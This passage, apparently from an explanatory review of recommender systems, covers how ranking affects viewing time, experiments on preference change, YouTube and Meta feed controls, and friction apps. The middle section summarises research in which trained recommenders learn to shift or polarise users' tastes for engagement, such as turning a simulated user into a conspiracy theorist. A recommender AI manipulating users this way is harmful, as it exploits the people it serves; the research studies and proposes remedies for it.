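There is little sign that people were happier without the ranking. Neither switch on X had a significant effect on well-being, and in the earlier Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, users rated ranked tweets slightly higher than chronological ones. But even paying people to cut their use by 39% improved well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations. A change of feed that barely altered use was unlikely to have a measurable effect on well-being, even if people regretted every extra minute they spent.

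Ranking can also redirect attention without adding to it. In the Reddit experiment from *The Ranking Effect*, described earlier, a post with a 30% chance of being chosen at the top would have about a 20% chance in sixth to tenth place. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts, so the order couldn't keep anyone scrolling for longer than that. Only 27 of the 585 participants said position had influenced them.

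### Short videos and better recommendations

A chronological feed is a less natural comparison for short-video apps, where most videos come from strangers. Researchers can instead compare two ways of recommending videos. In *WatchLens*, Kim and Lee (2026) built a TikTok-like site with 1,000 short videos in five categories and asked 30 university students to use it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. For the first two days, the suggestions beside each video came from that video's category, and for the last two, they came from all five categories. The order was reversed for half of the students.

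The median viewing time per session was 18 minutes with similar videos and just under 12 with mixed ones, although the interface and the pool of videos were the same. With similar videos, the students watched slightly more videos per session, a median of 25 instead of 23, and spent longer on each. So a simple change in what a site recommends can make a session about 50% longer.

It is less clear that this would increase people's total use, because the students had agreed to a daily minimum and could have made up the time in several short sessions. They also had to click to choose the next video, whereas on TikTok they would swipe. And they may have watched each video longer because they liked it more.

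A much larger experiment ran on one of China's biggest short-video platforms, where a typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random group of users, it slightly raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

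Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what the recommender learned from the sleep reminders. It had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. When those users responded to the reminders, the system recorded an interest in celebrities and later showed them more celebrity videos. The researchers describe this as a better match between videos and viewers, but the platform had said it wanted to reduce late-night use. Recommendations that better predict what people will watch late at night could easily be further from what those people would have chosen earlier in the evening.

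Netflix tested the effect of improving a recommender that was already good. In an experiment with 8.6 million people, it froze the recommender for some subscribers for 60 days in early 2025 while the others received every improvement. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the improvements increased total viewing. The researchers, all Netflix employees at the time, explain this with a model in which people watch more because the system finds them titles they prefer to doing something else, so more viewing means they are better served. But the model leaves out self-control problems, so it can't be used to tell whether some subscribers watched more than they intended.

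### How much of the overuse ranking could explain

These experiments show that ranking increases use, but none measured how much of the increase was unwanted. Combining the results gives rough bounds. Suppose someone spends 100 minutes a day on Facebook and, based on the model's 31% average, would have chosen 69 in advance. A chronological feed would cut their time by 20 minutes if the 20% estimate holds for them. The share of overuse that ranking causes depends on how many of those 20 minutes are among the 31 they would not have chosen.

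| The 20 minutes lost | Unwanted minutes removed | Share of the 31 unwanted minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All unwanted | 20 | 65% |
| Unwanted in the same proportion as the rest | 6 | 20% |
| All wanted | 0 | 0% |

On these numbers, at least a third of the overuse would remain under a chronological feed, whichever minutes the person lost. But the two percentages come from different people, and the 31% covers six apps, not Facebook alone. The range might also be quite different for a short-video feed, where ranking determines nearly everything people see. The bounds suggest that ranking doesn't cause all overuse, at least on Facebook in 2020, but it could still cause most of it or hardly any.

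The long-run effects could differ too. The tests of chronological feeds lasted three months at Meta and seven weeks on X, while Facebook's experiment with quality terms, described earlier, showed one result after a month and the opposite after two years. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep some users out of ranking changes for at least twelve months and to publish the combined results.

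Even a long experiment would need to measure more than time. Allcott and colleagues distinguish merely engaging features from addictive ones. Both keep people on an app for longer, but people choosing in advance would keep the engaging features and remove the addictive ones. Researchers could apply this test to ranking by randomly giving people a ranked or a chronological feed and offering everyone the same tool for limiting their use. If ranking causes unwanted use, people with the ranked feed should set limits that cut more of their time, and should give up more money to keep those limits.

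## Do recommenders change what their users want?

Surveys and limit-setting experiments measure a feed against its users' own preferences. Suppose Nina, after two years of nightly clips, no longer cares for history videos and wouldn't set a limit if offered one. She likes her feed and has no second-order desire that conflicts with it, so by those standards nothing is wrong. But if the feed helped form the preferences by which she judges it, her satisfaction is weak evidence that she controls her attention.

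Friends and schools change people's tastes too, but recommenders raise a special worry because a platform can profit from the change. Its software may therefore push tastes in whatever direction keeps people watching.

### How a change of taste can pay

Suppose a recommender must show Nina one of two items today and will recommend something to her again tomorrow. Item A doesn't change her tastes. Item B appeals to her less now but shifts her tastes towards something she will watch for longer.

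| | Engagement today | Engagement tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Item B | 3 | 8 | 11 |

A system that counts only the current session picks A. One that also counts tomorrow's engagement, weighted at a fraction $\delta$ of today's, picks B when $3 + 8\delta > 5 + 5\delta$, which means when $\delta$ is above two-thirds. Nobody at the company has to intend to change Nina. Software that tries both items on enough people will find that B brings higher totals, even if it has no representation of taste.

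Some tastes are worth more to a platform than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two possible reasons: the platform may have more content to satisfy those tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. They write that recommenders have traditionally chosen recommendations for their immediate results, but that companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions produces the highest total reward.

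Limiting a recommender to short-term planning doesn't solve the problem of unwanted influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people distrust later recommendations, so only a system that ignores later effects would choose it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon can reward other kinds of influence. In another of the paper's examples, a user named Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the system loses 100 points by showing him the first one. That video also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100 points, so the strategy yields a net gain once the system plans three recommendations ahead.

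A company may also be wrong about whether its system is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose score depends on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users (or driving some away) until those who remain are easier to predict. To see which training methods would lead software to take the second approach, they used a simple game in which a learner can gain an extra half point now but lose a full point in the next round. A short-sighted learner should always take the half point, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners at once and kept replacing the worst with copies of the best. These learners often gave up the half point, although each one's learning rule still counted only the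 present round.

Staff play a role similar to the outer loop's when they keep whichever version of a feed retains the most users after several months. Even if the feed's model predicts only the next click, this selection favours any version that happens to change users in profitable ways.

### Simulated users

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site, where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic and users who liked the top article came back more often. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. Because the researchers wrote these effects on users into the simulation, the result is evidence about training methods, not about people. As a remedy, they tried repeatedly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game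 but not on the news site.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this problem "user tampering" and define it with a thought experiment. They imagine training the same recommender in a world where recommendations have no effect on people's preferences. If the real recommender would ever choose differently from the imaginary one, it exploits user tampering. The definition applies whether or not the change is bad, so it would also cover a system that introduced people to jazz because jazz lovers listen for longer.

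The simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that showed one of them 30 political articles in a row. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click. It did not change the centrist's views, because it had no way to polarise that user.

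The result depends heavily on the assumption that opposing articles polarise people, which has some support from research on social media. The manipulative policy also earned rewards similar to those of a simple policy that recommends at random for ten articles and then sticks with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training kept producing the manipulative policy anyway. The similar rewards also suggest that a company could sometimes rule out such policies without losing much reward.

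The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows most directly why satisfaction can mislead. The simulated users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave recommenders an incentive to move users towards those tastes. They then scored each recommender against the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

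| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary far-sighted recommender did best when judged by users' tastes at the time, but the value of its recommendations was about zero when judged by the tastes users started with. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. The third recommender did far better on the other two scores, but its engagement was 30% lower than the ordinary far-sighted recommender's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

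A platform could try this method before launching a new ranking, since it needs only logs of what people saw and chose, plus an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. In the simulation, a model trained on such logs predicted users' tastes almost as well as one given the true rules. With real people, nobody could check those predictions directly. A random feed is also an odd baseline for how someone's tastes would develop without a recommender, since most people would hear about music and news from friends.

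### Real users

Field experiments mostly address the simpler question of whether people change at all when their feed does. In a 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues moved some people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they became more conservative on current political questions, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not change. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these views.

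The algorithm also affected whom people followed. After the experiment, 11.7% of those who had switched to it followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. If the people who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have shown them about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed people who never left it.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects, but they infer this from the lack of change when people turned it off and did not follow participants for longer. The people who began on the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, may also differ from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure. The experiment also doesn't show that the incentive from the simulations operated on X. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and some people were persuaded, but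 nothing indicates that X gained engagement because their opinions had changed.

Other experiments found little effect. The chronological feed that Guess and colleagues tested on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes, much like turning the algorithm off on X. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that YouTube leads people into ever more one-sided videos. They altered recommendations to create those conditions in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, and found limited effects on polarization. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum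 and colleagues (2023) also warned that academic experiments can't reliably detect small effects.

Some changes in users' behavior take months to develop. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes an experiment in which YouTube made its home page recommendations more diverse. The number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the effect kept growing during more than four months of testing. When the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements it played, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. These are changes in habits and not necessarily in tastes, but they are a reason not to treat a study that finds no effect in a single sitting as evidence about two years of use.

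People can also behave differently without wanting anything different. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 films the site rated most suitable and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers only asked users what they expected of films in the second, which brought those films to mind, and left the third alone. Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Asking about films raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, while making them available for recommendation raised it by 1.8.

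Recommendations also made users less uncertain about films they hadn't seen and moved their expectations towards the site's predictions. So users were at least partly learning which films they would like, which is different from coming to like new kinds of film. But this counts as learning only if the predictions are accurate, and a commercial site could just as easily move expectations towards whatever it wanted to promote.

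In other cases, the recommender detects a taste that users already had. Luo and colleagues think this happened with the Chinese platform's sleep reminders, which might seem to have given people a taste for celebrities. Viewing logs can't easily distinguish a new taste from a newly detected one. Giving both groups in an experiment the same unranked selection afterwards and comparing their choices would help.

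### When a change is welcome

Many changes of taste are welcome. Liang and Willemsen gave people a tool for exploring a music genre of their choice, and over six weeks the top tracks in their Spotify profiles moved somewhat closer to that genre. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Aristotle thought moral education should train desires through habit, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A rule against all influence on preferences would forbid these too.

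We can't tell from the numbers in the two-session example whether the recommender's influence is harmful, because item B could be an introduction to jazz or a conspiracy video. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose case can look harmless or even good with a different story and the same mathematics.

One approach is to ask what caused the change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates learning, which leaves people better informed about what they want, from changes of value, which do not. The MovieLens users who discovered a film they would enjoy are a clear case of learning. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that whether a system should follow someone's changed moral judgements depends on how the change came about, including whether the person still weighed all the information. But Nina may acquire a taste for jazz without becoming better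 informed, and it would be strange to call the change illegitimate for that reason.

Another approach is to consider the method of influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments, but adds that researchers disagree about how to tell them apart in practice. Tastes are especially hard to classify this way, since people come to love jazz by hearing it often, usually without noticing the effect, and hardly ever because of an argument.

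People's reactions might be a better guide. Sahebi and Formosa's test is whether someone would still endorse an end after learning how they acquired it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) quotes a similar view from Susser and colleagues, that people who learn they have been manipulated "feel played". Asking people would catch some manipulation, but it fails in the worst cases, such as Bob's, because once converted he would thank the system for showing him the truth.

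Asking the earlier Bob avoids that problem, but a system that always served people's original preferences would keep acting on wishes they had outgrown. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, no matter how miserable he was.

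Their own proposal would allow influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. This protects Bob, because his original self objects. It would also stop a recommender from teaching Nina to like jazz if she dislikes it now, however glad she would be later. In many of their examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

Part of the trouble is that their model cannot directly express a desire about one's own desires, as they acknowledge. Nina might dislike jazz but want to like it. Liang and Willemsen's participants could express such a wish by choosing a genre, so asking people first would handle many cases. It would miss tastes that people are glad they acquired but would never have thought to request. A platform could allow for those by telling people how their feed is changing and letting them undo the change, along with any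 follows that resulted from it.

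## Do the controls that platforms offer change the feed?

An undo button is useful only if it changes what the feed shows. Platforms already offer many ways to correct a recommender, and the argument for them begins with the fact that behaviour doesn't reveal people's reasons. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. A single instruction from the user could correct this.

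Controls also allow for differences between people. The nurse who enjoys her hour of cookery videos can leave her feed alone while Nina asks for fewer clips, and no lawmaker has to choose between them. People who run platforms make a similar case. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* includes a post linked to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, which argues that as software gets better at predicting what people want, "our sense of agency gets smaller".

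But controls also take effort to use. They can return some control over attention only if people find and use them, and if the feed then changes and stays changed.

### From buttons to typed requests

The simplest controls let users respond to one item at a time. YouTube users can click "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" beside a recommended video, dislike a video, or delete it from their watch history. Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists similar buttons for the company's apps. People can use these controls only after an unwanted item has appeared, and a click on "Not interested" doesn't indicate whether the subject, the creator or the tone was the problem.

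Topic controls are broader. TikTok has sliders for broad subjects, while Instagram shows users an editable list of topics inferred from their activity. According to Social Media Today, Instagram began testing this list for its short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. Users can tap a topic to see example videos, which helps when a label like "wellness" could mean yoga or unproven cures.

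Keyword filters hide posts that contain words the user has listed. They are predictable but crude. A filter for "flood" would hide a post about a flood of job offers and let through an uncaptioned video of a submerged street.

A reset discards what the recommender has inferred about a user. Instagram's reset keeps the accounts a user follows unless they choose to unfollow some, and the recommendations then adapt to new behaviour. Nina would lose her history videos along with the clips, and the clips would return if she kept watching them.

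Non-personalised feeds change the ranking more than any button does because they ignore the user's behaviour. The chronological feed is the best-known alternative to engagement ranking, and Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a non-personalised option for recommendations. However, people who choose these options also give up most of the sorting.

The newest controls let people type requests. In February 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced "Dear Algo", which lets people ask in a public post for more or less of something. PPC Land reports that each request lasted three days. According to Syzov's Ukrainian-language guide, *The Next Step in the Evolution of Social Networks* (2026), a private version followed in June and let people choose one, three or seven days.

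Facebook added typed requests to its "Your Algorithm" control on 13 October 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that people can describe what they want to see in the main feed and in short videos, and that Facebook may ask a follow-up question after someone clicks "Interested" or "Not interested". Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session. It also says that it combines the instructions with existing signals, so a typed request is one of many influences on the ranking.

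### Finding the button

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and weighted the answers to match the age and gender mix of YouTube's adult users. Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but 44% didn't know about "Not interested", and almost two-thirds didn't know about "Don't recommend channel".

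Among people who knew about those two buttons and had received recommendations they didn't want, 83% had used "Not interested" and 81% had used "Don't recommend channel". This counts against the view that people ignore controls mainly because they are content with the feed. However, the question was whether people had ever used a button to remove unwanted recommendations, so a single use, however long ago, would count.

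Regular use seems to be much rarer. *Shape Your Feed*, a paper from Meta (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that few people volunteer feedback and that everyone else mostly gets the standard ranking. Far more people hid like counts when Meta made hiding them the default, which suggests that most people wouldn't use even a very good control. Trattner concludes that controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

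### What YouTube's buttons remove

Two audits tested YouTube's buttons and reached almost opposite conclusions about one of them. The first, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), drew on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. When a volunteer clicked the button, the extension sent YouTube one of its four built-in feedback signals, depending on the volunteer's group. The button did nothing for a control group, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

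Liu and colleagues ran 139 simulated users in August 2022. Each user watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as antitheism or the American political right, for up to half an hour per video. Each user then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating one strategy 40 times. For example, some clicked "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage, while others only refreshed the page.

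The table combines the survey with both audits. Engadget reported Mozilla's figures for each button.

| Button | Adults who knew of it | Users' rating, from 1 to 5 | Similar videos prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 56% | 3.4 | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 4.1 | 43% | 49% |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 3.8 | 29% | 77% |
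| Dislike | 94% | 2.5 | 12% | 45% |

The dislike figure in the last column is for videos that the simulated users had already watched. Disliking newly recommended videos reduced the topic by 30%.

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's audit of volunteers and the most effective in the audit that used simulated users. Part of the explanation is probably that the simulated users rejected every video they found on the unwanted topic and watched none in between. A volunteer might reject one video about a celebrity and watch another that evening, which would give YouTube conflicting evidence. Mozilla's results are therefore closer to what people get in ordinary use, while the simulated users' results are closer to what a determined person could achieve.

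The 88% also comes from only 200 recommendations, the top ten homepage videos for five simulated users on each of four topics. About 57 were on the unwanted topic before the clicks and 7 afterwards. That is a large drop, but a larger test could easily give a different percentage.

The audits also differ in what they counted. "Don't recommend channel" almost completely removed the channels that the simulated users had rejected, but similar channels still filled between 16% and 24% of the homepage, depending on the topic. A person who used the button to get rid of the whole topic would therefore be disappointed.

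*The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* reports that YouTube rejected Mozilla's criticism, arguing that the method ignored how its controls work. This defence is reasonable if a button is meant to remove only one video, because recommending a similar one is then not a failure. But someone who clicks "Not interested" can't easily find out which videos the click affects. Many of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that the controls changed nothing.

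None of the strategies significantly affected the recommendations beside a video that was playing. For someone like Nina, these recommendations may matter more than those on the homepage, because they help determine what people watch next.

### Better buttons without a better ranking

Meta tested Shape Your Feed on live traffic for several months among adults in the United States and Canada. The test separated the effect of a better control from the effect of acting on what users said. A language model suggested specific reasons for wanting more or less of each post, based on its content, and users could choose a reason with one tap. The system can also accept typed and spoken requests, but the test used only the suggested reasons.

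When Meta showed the new options alongside fixed ones such as "spam", in the same style and with equal exposure, the new options received 76% of the taps. One group got the new options with the old ranking, and another got them with a ranking that also used people's answers.

| Change compared with the usual feed | New options only | New options and new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the control | +3.30% | +2.90% |
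| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (could be chance) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (could be chance) | −2.74% |
| Consumption in new areas of interest | −0.03% (could be chance) | +0.16% |

With the new options alone, people used the control more, but their feeds did not measurably improve. A platform that reported only the first row could present the new options as a success for user control.

Meta's standard ranking already estimated how likely each user was to click "Show Less" on a post, and these estimates help explain the result. Xu and colleagues compared the estimates for posts that matched people's stated wishes and posts that didn't. The 90th percentile was 0.208 for the matching posts and 0.199 for the others, so the model hardly distinguished between them, even though Meta had been collecting people's objections.

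The new system keeps a written profile of what each user wants. It searches for extra posts that fit any new interest. A language model then scores all the candidates against the profile, and the system removes those that conflict too strongly and re-ranks the rest.

The improvements were small, but the averages presumably include many people who never used the control, so the effect on those who did could be larger. Fewer dislikes also don't show that people spent their time as they wanted to, since someone could get the topics they asked for and still scroll for longer than they intended.

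### Feeling in control

Many proposals would have platforms explain their recommendations. In *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) planned an experiment to separate the effects of explanation from those of control. It would use five versions of a news site. One only shows recommendations, and another first tells people what data it will collect. The other three also give this notice, but one lets people refuse the data collection, one lets them choose what share of the news an algorithm will recommend, and one lets them do both.

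Explanation alone may not help people. A notice that software is using their data may mainly remind them that they can't do anything about it.

*Out of control?*, an experiment with 248 people, found that explicit settings in a news recommender increased perceived agency. All five versions of the recommender ended with the same twelve headlines, whatever the person had chosen. This kept the news itself from affecting people's answers, but it meant the experiment could test only how people felt about a control, not whether it improved their feeds. People can feel more in control without having more influence over their attention, and a platform could produce that feeling with a slider that has no effect.

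Showing people what their changes did may be the best protection against such a slider. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for five kinds of data, including search history and friends' activity. An icon on each video showed which kind had contributed most, so someone who turned up the slider for their stated interests could check whether more videos came from that source. A diary recorded how searches, follows and skipped videos had changed the mix over time. The 19 people who tried it said these features helped them understand how their actions affected recommendations.

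A mock-up can't show whether people would keep using the sliders or end up with better feeds. *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation* (2024) points out that this gap is common because researchers seldom get to evaluate such features in live news systems.

### Items that no setting can reach

A control can work as intended and still fail to bring up what someone wants. The computer scientists Sarah Dean, Sarah Rich and Benjamin Recht studied this problem in a 2020 paper on recommendations and user agency. They call an item reachable for a user if the user could bring it into their recommendations by some action, such as changing old ratings or rating new items.

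Suppose a recommender gives each video two numbers, one for history and one for comedy, and lets Nina set a slider from 0 to 1 for each topic. It multiplies each slider's value by the matching number, adds the results, and shows the video with the highest score.

| Video | History | Comedy | Score with history 1, comedy 0 | Score with both at 1 | Score with history 0, comedy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
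| Lecture | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Comedy clip | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Funny history video | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Nina can set both sliders however she likes, but no setting puts the funny history video first, even though it is the only one that combines her interests. If $h$ and $c$ are the slider settings, its score is $1.5(h+c)$, which is at most three times the higher setting. Either the lecture or the clip always scores four times that setting. If the recommender rated the funny history video 3 on each scale instead of 1.5, it would come first with both sliders at 1.

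Real feeds show many items, so the funny video would appear third in a pool this small. In a pool of millions, thousands of lectures and clips could rank above it. A finer slider wouldn't help, but filtering out lectures and clips or adding a new signal for the combination would. Items can also be unreachable if retrieval never selects them for ranking. Shape Your Feed partly addresses this by fetching extra posts when someone states a new interest.

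An item may be reachable in principle, but it is hardly available to Nina if she must re-rate 300 videos to get it. Dean, Rich and Recht therefore also examine how much effort users need to change their recommendations. In the YouTube audit, simulated users tried six ways to remove a topic from the recommendations beside a playing video, and none reliably worked.

### Whether a correction lasts

Liu and colleagues measured recommendations immediately after the last click, so their results don't show whether the unwanted topics came back. Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the person does afterwards. The answer depends on how the platform combines the two. In Shape Your Feed, the final score is

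$$s = \alpha\, m + (1-\alpha)\, e$$

where $m$ is how well a post matches the user's stated wishes, $e$ is the usual prediction of engagement, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the wishes.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.4 and Nina asks for fewer provocative clips. The numbers are invented.

| | Clip: engagement | Clip: match | Clip: score | Friend's post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before her request | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
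| Just after it | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| A month later, after she has watched several clips | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Nina's request works at first. Then a few clips get through and she watches them, which raises the engagement prediction enough to outweigh her request, even though it is still on record. If the system instead removes anything with a match below −0.4, the clip stays out however much she watches. Shape Your Feed uses both a weighted score and a cut-off of this kind, so the outcome depends on where Meta sets the cut-off.

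A defender of the first design could say that the feed is responding to a change in what Nina wants, but she may equally have given in to the impulse she was trying to guard against. Trattner would decide according to what the user asked for. A request to see less of a topic is a soft preference, which can adapt to later behaviour, but pausing a topic for a month or excluding it until further notice is an instruction, and reading one related article shouldn't cancel it.

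Many existing controls don't make clear how far or for how long a request will apply, though TikTok does say that its topic controls won't eliminate a subject entirely. Threads lets people choose one, three or seven days, which suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series but is much too short for a recovering gambler who never wants to see betting tips again. Meta ran its Shape Your Feed test for longer than the system's "semantic memory retention window", so at least that version appears to have stored people's requests for only a limited time.

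Auditors could first test a control by checking whether an excluded topic returns before its term ends. Simulated users could exclude a topic for 30 days and record their feeds daily, with half of them watching one related video on the tenth day. If the topic came back only for that half, later behaviour had overridden the instruction; if it came back for both halves, the instruction had stopped working on its own. The auditors would also have to search for the topic and visit accounts the user follows, because Trattner wants a pause on recommendations to leave search results and followed accounts unchanged.

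"Show less" is harder to test, because its effect has to be measured against the feeds of similar people who didn't tap it. Suppose that Nina taps it during a week of floods, when flood videos make up 20% of her feed, and a month later they make up 5%. If the share also fell from 20% to 6% for similar people who didn't tap, the control accounts for only one of the 15 percentage points. If a second flood had instead raised their share to 30% and left hers at 15%, the control would have halved her share, even though it had fallen by only five points. People are most likely to complain about a topic when it is at its peak, so before-and-after comparisons will usually overstate the control's effect.

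The YouTube audit avoided this by including simulated users that only refreshed the page. The unwanted topic's share of their homepages rose by an average of 32%, although this could have been chance. Mozilla's inactive button served the same purpose for real people. A platform could repeat that design, but it would have to deliberately ignore some users' requests. It could instead calculate, each time Nina opens the app, which posts she would have seen without her instruction. This would honor every request, but it is less accurate over longer periods, because a month of different recommendations will also have changed what Nina watches and so what the system predicts for her.

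## Do time limits, delays and redesigned interfaces help?

Even a feed that followed all of Nina's instructions could keep her watching longer than she meant to. She might ask for history videos, get excellent ones and still forget to answer Sam. Some tools try to help people decide when to open an app, what to do there and when to stop, without changing the ranking.

A time limit, delay or redesigned interface might cut the time people spend on an app, make them feel more in control, or bring their use closer to what they intended. Researchers often treat one of these results as a sign of the others, but a tool can achieve one without the others. If Nina replaces an hour of clips with an hour-long lecture she had been meaning to watch, she saves no time, but her use is closer to what she intended. If her phone locks her out halfway through a message to Sam, she spends less time on it but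 can't finish what she meant to do.

### How the designs are meant to work

Most of these designs assume that people open apps and stay in them partly out of habit, and would often choose differently if they stopped to think. Designers therefore add friction, a delay or extra step that interrupts habitual use. For example, someone who has to wait a few seconds after tapping an app's icon may notice that they had no reason to open it.

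A reminder appears later, perhaps after ten minutes, and shows her how long she has been watching. A limit closes the app when her time is up. As with the limits discussed earlier, it may do little if she can lift it at once, but she may abandon the tool if she can't.

Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. If a platform removes autoplay, the viewer has to start the next video, so the end of each video becomes a natural place to leave.

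She could also make a plan for a single session, which *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) calls a "microplan". For instance, she might queue three videos and stop when the queue ends. That way she sets her limit before the first video catches her attention.

### A delay before the app opens

When people try to open an app they have chosen to restrict, the app one sec makes them wait briefly, shows a message, and then lets them continue or turn back. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 people for six weeks. On average, participants turned back on 36% of their attempts. By the end, they were also trying to open the restricted apps 37% less often than in the first week.

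The two effects multiply. If Nina tried to open an app 20 times a day at first, she would later try about 13 times and open it about 8 times. Grüning and colleagues reported that openings fell by 57% overall.

The fall in attempts suggests that the habit had weakened. But the researchers compared participants with their own first week, not with similar people who had no delay. People may well install such an app when their phone use is at its worst, and some would have cut down anyway. People who open an app less often could also stay longer each time, so fewer openings don't necessarily mean less time spent. Participants did report spending less time on the restricted apps and being more satisfied with their use. Riedel, one of the researchers, develops the app.

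In a separate online experiment, researchers tested each part of the one sec app on its own while 500 people chose whether to watch social media clips. The option to turn back had the strongest effect. The delay also helped, but the message urging people to think did not. So people may need an easy way to turn back more than advice, and a platform could offer one cheaply.

### Reminders and limits

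In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, which they could easily bypass or turn off. Kentucky sued the company in October 2024, and Louisville Public Media (2024) read parts of the complaint that the state had failed to black out properly. According to the complaint, TikTok found in its own experiment that the time-limit prompts cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or by 1.4%.

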